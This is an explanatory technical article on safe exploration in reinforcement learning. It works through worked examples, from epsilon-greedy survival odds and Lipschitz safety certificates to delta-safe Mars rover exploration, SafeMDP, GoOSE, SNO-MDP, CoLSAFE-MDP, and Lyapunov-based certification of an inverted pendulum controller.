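# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when the policy determines performance, risk and data

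## Why the policy decides what is learned and what is risked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent may be a program that steers a robot, plays a game or issues commands to other software. It acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. A failed attempt in a game or simulator wastes little more than computing time, but failures elsewhere can do serious damage. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world while it learns to fly. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the data needed for learning while keeping to a safety constraint throughout training, not only afterwards.

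The difficulty is circular because an agent learns whether a place is dangerous by going there or near it, and the policy that decides where it goes also earns the reward. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that in this setting the policy determines not only how well the agent performs, as is usual in reinforcement learning, but also what is safe and where the agent can take measurements.

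### States, policies and visits

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each step t the environment is in some state s_t, for instance a position on a map or the angle and speed of a joint. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to the next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy π is the agent's rule, deterministic or random, for picking an action in each state. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

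Since every action leads somewhere, a policy also settles how often the agent is in each state. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual formula for this state-visitation distribution:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step t. The factor (1−γ) makes d^π(s) sum to one over all states. Equivalently, d^π(s) is the probability that a run ends in state s if it has probability 1−γ of ending after each step.

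In a small example of the formula, an agent starts at a place S that it knows well. At each step it moves with probability q to an unknown place E, from which it never returns. The chance that it is still at S after t steps is (1−q)^t, so the sum is a geometric series and E's share of the discounted visits is γq / (1 − γ(1−q)). With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, that is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%. With q = 0 the share is zero, and the agent never learns whether E is safe because it never observes E, however long it runs. With q = 0.01 the share is about 8%, but an agent that runs indefinitely still reaches E with probability 1. A small share of discounted visits therefore doesn't imply a small chance of ever going there.

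The expected number of steps the agent spends at E determines its expected reward, the expected harm and how much data it collects there. With γ = 0.9 a run lasts ten steps on average, and with q = 0.1 the agent spends an average of 4.7 of them at E. If each step at E gives a reward of 1 and does one unit of harm, while S gives no reward and does no harm, the expected reward and the expected harm are both 4.7. The agent can also expect 4.7 observations from E. Lowering q reduces the harm, but it reduces the reward and the observations by the same proportion.

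Only some safety constraints add up harm in this way. A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total of a separate cost, so the size of d^π(s) matters. Other methods forbid certain states outright, so a single visit is a violation.

### What a safety constraint adds

The remark by Berkenkamp and colleagues that the policy controls the data also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, where safety is not at issue. An agent in a video game sees only the screens its policy reaches, and if it never opens a certain door, it never learns what is behind it. This is why textbooks discuss the trade-off between exploitation (choosing the action that currently seems best) and exploration (trying actions of uncertain value).

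In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that lacks data can go and collect them, and a bad visit loses it only some reward before the game restarts. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2011) observes that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms depend on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other by some suitable policy, and adds that this rarely holds in practice. Where it fails, as it does at E, a visit can do lasting harm, so the constraint applies to data collection too.

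Supervised learning does not have this problem because the data is collected beforehand. A classifier that mislabels a photograph during training does not change which photograph comes next. Bayesian optimisation is closer to reinforcement learning because the learner chooses its own data. It searches for the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible, using a statistical model of the function to choose each one. The trials may also be subject to a safety limit. The SafeOpt algorithm tries only settings that it can certify as safe, and Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used an extended version to tune a quadrotor's controller.

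*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) contrasts SafeOpt with an agent in a Markov decision process. SafeOpt can evaluate any input it has certified, whatever it evaluated before, whereas the agent can reach a state only through the states on the way. A safe state is therefore useful to the agent only if a safe path leads there and away again. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' work on a simulated pendulum, changing the policy also changes which states are safe.

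### Why random exploration fails

The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1−ε the agent takes the best action it knows, and with probability ε it takes a random one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that rules of this kind have no mechanism for avoiding dangerous situations. Suppose ε is 10% and one action in four is fatal in every state. Even if the best action the agent knows is never fatal, each step kills the agent with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.975^100, or about 8%.

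Exploring less often does not help much. With ε at 1%, the agent has a 78% chance of surviving 100 steps, but it now needs 1,000 steps to try as many random actions as before, and its chance of surviving those is again about 8%. Survival depends on the number of random actions. On average, the agent takes three harmless ones before the fatal one, however often it explores.

Letting exploration fade out does not help either if the agent must be sure of learning everything. If ε shrinks as 1/t, the risks at successive steps still add up to infinity, and the agent is certain to die eventually. If ε shrinks as 1/t², the agent has a 64% chance of surviving forever, but it takes fewer than two random actions on average over its whole life.

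Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a similar but far more general result. They consider agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, and with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost even the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the agent cannot obtain near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. Their definition of optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference, counts as optimal.

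The theorem's bleak conclusion applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It may not hold for an agent that starts with some knowledge or has a source of advice, and Cohen and colleagues go on to design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

More purposeful exploration can be worse than random exploration. The R-max algorithm treats whatever it has not yet tried as highly rewarding, so it heads straight for it. Moldovan and Abbeel ran a version of R-max on simulated terrain where the agent could go down any cliff but could not climb a steep one, and the agent got stuck at the bottom.

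### Estimating what the agent has not visited

To do better, an agent needs to infer something about a state before entering it, and it needs some measure of how far to trust the inference. That measure is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Berkenkamp distinguishes it from randomness in the system itself. For example, enough measurements will reveal a drone's weight, but gusts of wind will keep varying however many flights it makes.

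A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value for every input and a margin of uncertainty that shrinks near measured points. The user supplies a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at any two inputs correlate. In the simplest case, the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere before the agent takes a single noiseless measurement. Afterwards, the standard deviation at a point whose value has a correlation of ρ with the measured one is √(1−ρ²). This is 0.44 for a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9 and 0.995 for a distant point with ρ = 0.1, where the agent has learned almost nothing. With a fixed kernel, the uncertainty after any number of measurements depends on where the agent measured, not on the values it found. The policy determines where the agent measures, and so how uncertain the predictions remain.

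The prediction and the margin together give a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Safe exploration needs an unusually strong kind of interval because the agent relies on thousands of intervals to stay safe, so it is not enough for each to be right 99 times in 100. Berkenkamp and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true behaviour of the system lies inside the intervals for all states, all actions and all stages of learning *at once*.

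Many methods also use a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change between nearby points. For example, a safety measure might have to stay at or above zero and be unable to change by more than 0.2 per metre. Suppose the agent estimates its value at one spot as 0.6, give or take 0.2. In the worst case the true value is 0.4, so every point within two metres is safe, even if the agent has never visited it. In the best case the true value is 0.8, and the safe distance would be four metres. If more measurements at the same spot narrow the margin to 0.05, the agent can certify points up to 2.75 metres away. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses this rule to enlarge the set of states that the agent may enter.

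However, the certificate can be wrong if the constant is too low. If the measure can actually fall by 0.4 per metre, a point two metres from a spot with a true value of 0.6 may have a value of −0.2. Murali and colleagues assume that the constant is known, though they suggest that it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the smoothness bound usually used with Gaussian processes.

The two-metre figure illustrates pessimism, which means planning as if the worst model consistent with the data were true, and the four-metre figure illustrates optimism, which means planning as if the best one were. At S, a purely pessimistic agent never enters an unknown E, while a purely optimistic one enters at the first opportunity. Safe exploration generally uses pessimism to limit where the agent may go, and optimism to choose the permitted measurements that could open up the most new ground or reward.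 The reason for treating performance and safety differently, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), is that poor performance is tolerable during learning, but safety has to hold in every episode.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

None of this works without any prior knowledge, as the agent at S shows. It could be in either of two worlds, one where E is safe and gives a reward of 1 at every step, and one where E destroys the agent. Both worlds produce the same observations while the agent stays at S, so any given policy has the same probability p of ever entering E in both. To survive with probability at least 1−δ in the world where E is deadly, the agent needs p to be at most δ. But then, in the world where E is safe, it stays at S forever with probability at least 1−δ and earns 1 less per step than the best safe policy.

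This loss is called regret. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result, published by Bernasconi and colleagues in 2022, that without further assumptions no algorithm can both stay safe throughout with high probability and bring its average regret down to zero. This holds even in problems with a single state.

So the agent has to know something beforehand. Berkenkamp argues that it needs at least a safe starting point, since otherwise its first action may break the constraint. A car might begin by standing still or driving very slowly in the middle of its lane. Stradi and colleagues mention that many real applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

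A safe start is a much weaker assumption than a human supervisor or a backup strategy in every state, which Berkenkamp criticizes for assuming the problem away. It covers only a small region, and the best policy usually leads outside it. An agent with only a safe start can only stay where it is, so it also needs a way to relate states it has measured to states it has not, such as a Lipschitz constant or a kernel. If safety can change abruptly from one state to the next, as at the edge of a cliff, measurements on one side can't show whether the other is safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an everyday example of useful prior knowledge, in which someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

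Some researchers instead stop requiring safety at every moment. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) treats guaranteeing that the agent never runs an unsafe policy during training as typically impossible, and therefore counts the failures. With the algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the share of episodes that violate the constraint by more than any given amount shrinks towards zero. Whether such violations are acceptable depends on the harm. An advertiser can tolerate a few overspent budgets in the early weeks, but avoiding one car collision does not repair an earlier one, as Stradi and colleagues remark.

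All of this assumes that the designers have stated the constraint correctly. Berkenkamp separates two sources of unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning. In one, the designers know what counts as safe but do not know the environment. In the other, they have specified the wrong objective, and the agent would misbehave even with a perfect model of its environment. Safe exploration addresses only the first. An agent that has measured E in full detail will still enter it if the constraint does not count what happens there as harm.

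## A Mars rover that must always be able to return

A designer who cannot list every hazard in an unknown place can still require that the agent be able to return. Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition of safety on this requirement. They point out that careful people already follow it, as when a skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley with no lift. Their main test is a simulated Mars rover that can roll down slopes too steep for it to climb again. A real rover has to judge slopes for itself because instructions from Earth arrive late. With a delay of 16.6 minutes, the Mars Science Laboratory rover, Curiosity, could drive about 20 metres before hearing from its operators.

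### Getting home with probability δ

In an ergodic environment, the requirement rules nothing out because the agent can eventually undo any mistake. Helicopter flight is not ergodic, since a crash cannot be undone. But requiring a guaranteed return would be too strict, because even a careful flight carries a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user set a probability δ. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it can get home with probability at least δ when recalled at a random moment. A higher δ is stricter here, whereas in the previous section δ was the permitted chance of failure.

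The agent does not know exactly how its environment works, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment, or "world". An outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

E[ P(reach s_0 from S_T | π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here s_0 is home and S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled. The average E is over both the random events on the outbound journey and the possible worlds.

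If the recall comes with probability 1−γ after each step, S_T follows the state-visitation distribution of the outbound policy π. In a single known world, the left-hand side is then Σ d^π(s) v(s), where v(s) is the probability of getting home from s. For the agent at S from the previous section, v = 1 at S and v = 0 at E. With γ = 0.9 and a 1% chance per step of moving to E, about 8% of its discounted visits are to E, so it gets home with probability of about 92% and its policy is δ-safe for δ = 0.9. But the same agent is certain to end up at E if nobody ever recalls it, so the definition does not protect a mission that goes on forever.

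### Why a list of safe places is not enough

Moldovan and Abbeel reject the simpler approach of listing the safe states and actions and forbidding everything else, because whether a state or action is safe can depend on the actions that follow. In their small example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a trap.

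Safety also depends on how often the rover visits a risky place. Suppose that crossing a patch of loose sand strands the rover one time in ten. A policy that crosses it once has a 90% chance of getting the rover home, but one that crosses it ten times has about a 35% chance. With δ = 0.8, the first policy is safe and the second is not. This is why Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as a property of policies.

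The agent must also be able to return without knowing which world it is in. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the way back from a place B leads through U in one and through L in the other. Both worlds have a way back, but an agent at B cannot tell which one to take, so it chooses correctly with probability one half. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that succeeds often enough across all the worlds, not just some return policy for each world.

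A third shortcut is to average the possible worlds into one model and plan in that. Suppose a slope on the way home is always climbable in one world and never climbable in another, and the two are equally likely. The averaged model treats this epistemic uncertainty as randomness in the system, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and a rover that keeps trying is certain to climb it eventually. In reality, a rover that fails once will fail every time, and its chance of getting home is 0.5.

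### A bound that the rover can compute

The correct definition is hard to apply. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a maze. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and solving it means making each variable true or false so that at least one condition in every clause holds. In the maze, the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three gates, one for each condition, and a gate opens only if its condition holds. The agent considers every choice of true and false equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

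Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the true probability of return with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The rover plans in the averaged model after all, but with a penalty for every action whose outcome differs between worlds:

σ(s,a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s') − P̄(s')) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. P(s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s' in one possible world, and P̄(s') is its average over the belief. The penalty is zero if these probabilities are the same in every possible world. If a move either always works or never works, and the belief assigns probability w to it always working, the penalty is −2w(1−w).

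One of their small test grids shows the effect of the penalty. If the agent steps down to the east, it can get back unless an unseen square has one particular height out of five, so the true chance of return is 0.8. In the averaged model the agent is certain to get back eventually, after an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts. Each attempt adds a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, for an average total of 0.4, so the bound on the chance of return is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This implies a risk of 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. The agent took the step when δ was 0.6 or less but not when δ was 1, although any δ up to 0.8 would have justified it.

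With this bound, the rover's problem splits into two that standard methods can solve. First it computes the return policy that gives the highest bound from every state, which is an ordinary Markov decision process. The result is a value v(s) for each state s, a guaranteed minimum for the chance of getting home from there. The rover then looks for the outbound policy that explores the most, subject to

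E[ Σ γ^t ( (1−γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ

where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t. The first term adds up to the average of v over the state-visitation distribution, and the second subtracts the penalties for uncertain moves on the way out. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Moldovan and Abbeel solve it as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Its unknowns are how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, so the program chooses the visits directly and the policy follows from them.

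After every step, the rover updates its belief and solves both problems again, with its current position as the new home. A move that was too risky can then become acceptable. In another test grid, the agent at first avoided a descent because it had found no way back, but it found one after observing more of the map.

### Two square kilometres of Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first compared the explorers on random grids with heights from 1 to 5, where the agent could climb only one level at a time. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of squares that the agent explored, since an agent stuck in a pit cannot explore the rest of the grid. They call this result somewhat counterintuitive.

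The Martian test used height data from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. The data covered an area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into a grid of 100 by 50 squares, each 20 metres wide. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It took 15,000 steps at each safety level, and the measure of success was how much it reduced the entropy of its height map, meaning its remaining uncertainty about the heights.

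| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The rover with δ = 0.98 learned 2.4 times as much, and the one with δ = 0.70 learned 11 times as much. A rover that planned in the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with δ = 0.98. Moldovan and Abbeel report that safe exploration was no longer possible with δ = 1.0. This is probably because their belief treats heights as normally distributed, which gives every slope some chance of being too steep.

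The test covered a single stretch of terrain, so the exact ratios mean little. The 0.98 level applies to each plan separately, not to all 15,000 steps together. Planning took 5.9 seconds a step, or about 24 hours of computing for the whole run, compared with less than 7 hours for the unconstrained rover.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP, an algorithm that needs no large linear program, on terrain from the same part of Mars. They simplified the problem by assuming that the exact outcome of each action is known. Each state also has a safety value, which is unknown in advance, and the rover must never enter a state where it is below a threshold h. The rover can take noisy measurements of this value, and a Gaussian process uses them to predict it in other states.

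Under this assumption, a set of safe states is enough, because the outcome of a move never varies. A square that is safe to cross once is safe every time, so Moldovan and Abbeel's objection that repeated visits increase the total risk doesn't apply. The steepness of the ground also doesn't depend on the rover's policy, whereas the safe states of a pendulum depend on its controller.

SafeMDP lets the rover enter a state only if the state meets three conditions. It must be safe, meaning its safety measure is at or above the threshold even in the worst case. It must be reachable in one move from the present safe set. And it must be returnable, meaning the rover can get back to the earlier safe set, in any number of moves, through certified states. A flat ledge halfway up a cliff is safe but not reachable. A smooth crater floor may be safe and reachable, but it is not returnable if the walls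 are too steep to climb.

Suppose that in one round of the algorithm the threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 0.2 per metre, and the confidence interval for the rover's present square runs from 0.6 to 1.0. By the worst-case rule from the previous section, the rover can certify every square up to 0.6/0.2 = 3 metres away as safe. On a line of one-metre squares, that makes three new squares in each direction. Reachability extends by one move at a time, so only the nearest square in each direction can join the set that the rover may enter in this round, and only if the rover can also get back from it.

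Next the rover has to decide where to measure. The value at its current square could be as high as 1.0, which would certify squares up to five metres away. This makes the square an expander, a safe state where a good enough measurement would certify something new. If more measurements narrow the interval to between 0.60 and 0.65, even the highest value would certify squares only up to 3.25 metres away. No uncertified square on the line is that close, so the square is no longer an expander and there is no reason to measure there again.

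SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval. The rover drives there by the shortest path through certified states, takes a measurement, and updates the intervals and the safe set. SafeMDP stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. Choosing the widest interval gets the most information from each measurement, but Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that it can lead to long drives across known ground.

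### What SafeMDP guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is again the chance of failure, the rover never enters an unsafe state and completes its exploration after a finite number of measurements. Exploration is complete when the rover has certified every state that it could certify step by step from the start if it knew the safety measure to within ε wherever it had been. The rover never certifies a state that would remain in doubt even if it knew the safety measure exactly at the places it has visited.

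Even so, the rover may never reach some safe ground. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 per metre and squares one metre apart, a square must have a value of at least 0.2 for the rover to certify its neighbour. In a long corridor where every square has a value of 0.1, the rover can never certify the next square, although the whole corridor is safe. It also cannot reach a safe region that unsafe ground cuts off.

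The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε², so halving ε for higher accuracy multiplies the bound by at least four.

The theorem assumes that the rover knows in advance the result of every action, the Lipschitz constant, and a limit on how irregular the safety measure is relative to the kernel. It also assumes that the measurement noise is bounded and the starting set is safe. The rover must be able to travel between any two states in that set without leaving it. A single square where the rover can stand still meets this last condition.

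A Mars rover is unlikely to know the result of every action, because its wheels can slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) studies exploration in environments where outcomes are partly random. Its agent still needs to start with a set of states in which some action is always certain to keep it safe.

### A plain, a hill and a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover started on fairly flat ground. There was a hill in one corner that it could not climb and a crater in another that it could not leave. Its movement model treated Mars as flat, so every move was possible, and slopes affected only the safety measure. The safety rule prohibited climbing slopes steeper than 25 degrees but allowed downhill moves, so the return condition had to keep the rover out of the crater.

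They took the rover's real climbing limit to be 30 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel had allowed the same vehicle only 5 degrees, the steepest slope it could climb without slipping. The squares in one experiment are also 20 times as wide as those in the other, so the sizes of the two sets of results can't be compared.

Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach, without entering the crater or trying to climb the hill. It left out some safe squares near the crater, where it would have needed more data.

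Turchetta and colleagues also ran four alternatives, most of which lack one part of the method:

- Without the return condition, the rover took only safe steps but soon reached a place from which no safe path led to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, the rover still checked whether it could return. But its model of a flat Mars implied that it always could, so it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action.
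- Without expanders, the rover measured wherever it was most uncertain within the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.
- A rover that moved at random explored for a while and then attempted an unsafe action.

The return condition and the threshold therefore each fail without the other. The rover that lacked the threshold did check for a way back, but the check was useless because a returnability test is only as reliable as the model used to find the return route.

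### A margin narrower than the theorem requires

The rover in this experiment did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Its confidence intervals have a width of √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and the theorem requires

β_t = 2B + 300 I_t log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements so far, B limits the irregularity of the safety measure, and I_t is the most information that t measurements can give about it. Suppose that B is negligible, I_t is only 1 and δ is 5%. By the hundredth measurement, the margin is then more than 360 standard deviations. A rover with such a margin could hardly certify anything.

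Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which by the same formula gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, the true value lies below the interval about 8% of the time. The share of the rover's moves that were unsafe should be smaller than that, because most of the ground it crossed was well within the limit, and the limit was 5 degrees stricter than the rover needed.

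They made the change because a guarantee over many steps makes the rover very conservative, since every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of the permitted chance of failure. A fixed β is meant to provide safety in each iteration separately, which makes a large difference over a long run. With an independent 1% risk of failure in each iteration, a rover would have a 0.5% chance of getting through 525 iterations unharmed. Real risks on neighbouring squares are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but no theorem establishes how much higher.

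The experiment also departed from the theory by using the Gaussian process's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. In another departure, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process's settings to get both safety and good exploration from one-metre data. The experiment therefore shows that a less cautious rover with well-chosen settings stayed safe on one map, but the theorem doesn't cover that rover, because one that met the theorem's conditions would barely move.

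### Mapping only what the task needs

A rover usually has somewhere to go or something to collect, but SafeMDP maps the edge of the safe region in every direction, including those that do not matter for the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) argues that this wastes measurements and proposes an algorithm called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration).

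GoOSE can be added to any planner that ignores safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even in the worst case, and an optimistic set of states that could still be safe. The planner proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the rover goes there. If not, the rover takes measurements inside the pessimistic set that could help certify the target or the ground on the way to it. Eventually GoOSE either certifies the target or finds that it cannot do so at the chosen accuracy, in which case the planner has to propose another.

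GoOSE also expands the safe set faster. On a chain of m states where each certifies the next as safe, SafeMDP needs m−1 rounds to add the whole chain because it moves the boundary one step per round. GoOSE adds the chain in one round by repeating the expansion until nothing changes. In the worst case, when the task requires the whole safe region, GoOSE's bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeMDP's.

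Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on maps from 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs on each. To find a first safe path to the goal, GoOSE needed on average 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP and 38% as much computing time per iteration. SEO, a method from 2018, travelled far less than GoOSE while exploring, but it took about five times as long to compute as SafeMDP and is not guaranteed to find a path where one exists.

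The test was easier than the crater, however. GoOSE's rover had to avoid steep slopes both uphill and downhill, so it could reverse any safe move and the return condition had no effect. Before each run, the experimenters tuned the model to the site with 1,000 noisy height measurements, which they suggest could come from satellite images. They also fixed β at 3, so the theorem again did not cover the experiment.

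Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider a rover that collects rewards, such as scientific samples, whose locations are also unknown. With their algorithm, SNO-MDP, the rover first expands the safe region as in SafeMDP, then searches for reward only inside it, assuming that each square's reward is the highest value consistent with the data. They prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one within the region the rover can safely learn about.

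The first stage can take so long that the rover loses much of the reward it could have collected. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early. The rover assumes that every square that might be safe is safe. It assigns the highest plausible reward to the squares it has not certified and the lowest plausible reward to those it has. If the best plan under these assumptions stays within the certified region, further exploration cannot increase the rover's reward. For example, when the certified squares yield at least 0.8 per step and no other square could yield more than 0.7, the rover has no reason to check whether the others are safe. Wachi and Sui prove that stopping at this point preserves both safety and near-optimal reward.

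On a Martian grid of 40 by 30 squares, SNO-MDP with this test collected 78% of the reward that a rover with complete knowledge would have collected. Without the test, it collected 49%. A variant that also takes into account how likely each uncertified square is to be safe reached 81%, but it has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. SafeMDP, which is not designed to maximize reward, collected 34%. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action, though Wachi and Sui also fixed β at 2.

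In both methods, what the rover learns about safety depends on its task. The safety check stays equally strict, but the rover's map is less complete. If its operators later choose a different goal, or the rewards change, the rover may have to resume exploring in directions it previously had no reason to examine.

### Replacing the Gaussian process

Gaussian processes are demanding for a rover's small computer because the computation for an exact update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as much computation. In September 2026 Murali and colleagues published CoLSAFE-MDP, which keeps the two stages of SNO-MDP but estimates safety and reward more simply.

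The rover estimates each square using the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ. It stores a few running totals for every square. After each new measurement, the rover updates the totals only for squares within λ of it, so the work per measurement doesn't grow as measurements accumulate.

The margin of error around each estimate has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other is Lλ, where L is the Lipschitz constant. It accounts for how much the neighbours in the average may differ from the square itself, and more data does not reduce it. In Murali and colleagues' experiments, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so the margin could never fall below 0.08, and safe squares close to the threshold might never be certified. However, the margins hold for all squares and all steps at once with probability at least 1−δ,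 and the formula is tight enough in practice that they did not have to replace it with a fixed β.

On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP finished its exploration stage in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP, run with a fixed β of 4.1, had one. A single violation is weak evidence, but a margin without a joint guarantee allows this kind of failure.

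Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 states cannot all be different squares, because the grid has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe. This problem does not affect the comparison of computing times.

CoLSAFE-MDP's guarantee depends heavily on the Lipschitz constant, and Murali and colleagues used the same value on Mars as in their randomly generated worlds. That value, L = 0.08 per square, assumes the ground takes at least about seven squares to steepen from flat to the 29-degree limit. The ground may steepen much faster at the rim of a crater, where the guarantee would no longer apply. The method also expands the safe set more cautiously than SNO-MDP and needs more iterations. A rover using it therefore spends less time computing but has to take more measurements, and it may have to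 drive further to take them.

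## An inverted pendulum whose safe region changes with its controller

The safe positions of a pendulum balanced on its end depend on its policy, which engineers call a controller, whereas the steepness of a Martian slope does not depend on the policy. Gravity pulls a leaning pendulum over with a torque (a turning force) proportional to the sine of its angle from upright. Suppose the motor can exert at most half the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. Since sin 30° is 0.5, the motor can return the pendulum to upright from rest at any angle below 30 degrees. A controller that uses only two-fifths of the motor's maximum torque can do so only below about 11.5 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 20 degrees would therefore fall under this controller but could recover under one that uses the full torque.

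In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues published an algorithm that improves a controller while tracking how each change alters the set of safe states. They tested it on a simulated pendulum.

### Regions of attraction

They define safety by the controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller returns the system to its target without the system leaving the set. The target state is upright and motionless. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, so an upright pendulum may be outside the region if it is moving too fast.

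Testing a state directly would mean following the pendulum forever. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary. It assigns each state x a number v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If π(x) is the controller's action and f(x, π(x)) the state that follows, the test is

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

If this decrease condition holds at every state where v is at most c, apart from the target itself, those states form a region of attraction. When a system starts in this "level set", v falls at every step, so the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the target. If v fails to fall at a single state where v = 0.5, then c has to stay below 0.5, even if v falls at every state where its value is higher.

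Finding a suitable v is not easy in general. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the energy for mechanical systems. In their experiment, they use the total future cost under the controller, which falls at each step if every state away from the target has a positive cost. The choice of v matters because the certified region always has the shape of one of its level sets. If the true region of attraction has a different shape, some safe states stay uncertified.

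### Checking the decrease with an uncertain model

The algorithm does not know f exactly. It starts with a rough physical model and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors from measurements, each of which records the state that followed a given state and action. The result is a predicted next state with an uncertainty σ. The corresponding interval for the next value of v is

v(predicted next state) ± L_v β σ

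where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, and β sets how cautious the interval is. Suppose v is 2.0 at the present state and 1.7 at the predicted next one, with σ = 0.1, β = 2 and L_v = 1. The next value then lies between 1.5 and 1.9. Even the worst case is below 2.0, so the state passes. With σ = 0.2 the worst case would be 2.1 and the state would fail, perhaps only for lack of data.

No computer can check infinitely many states one by one, so the algorithm checks a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, the worst-case value at each grid point must be below v(x) − Lτ, where

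L = L_v (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the controller. If all three constants are 1, then L = 3. With τ = 0.02, the worst case must be below 1.94, so the example's value of 1.9 passes. With τ = 0.05, the limit drops to 1.85 and the same state fails. The formula includes L_π because the result at a grid point is less informative about nearby states if the controller acts very differently there, which makes abrupt controllers harder to certify.

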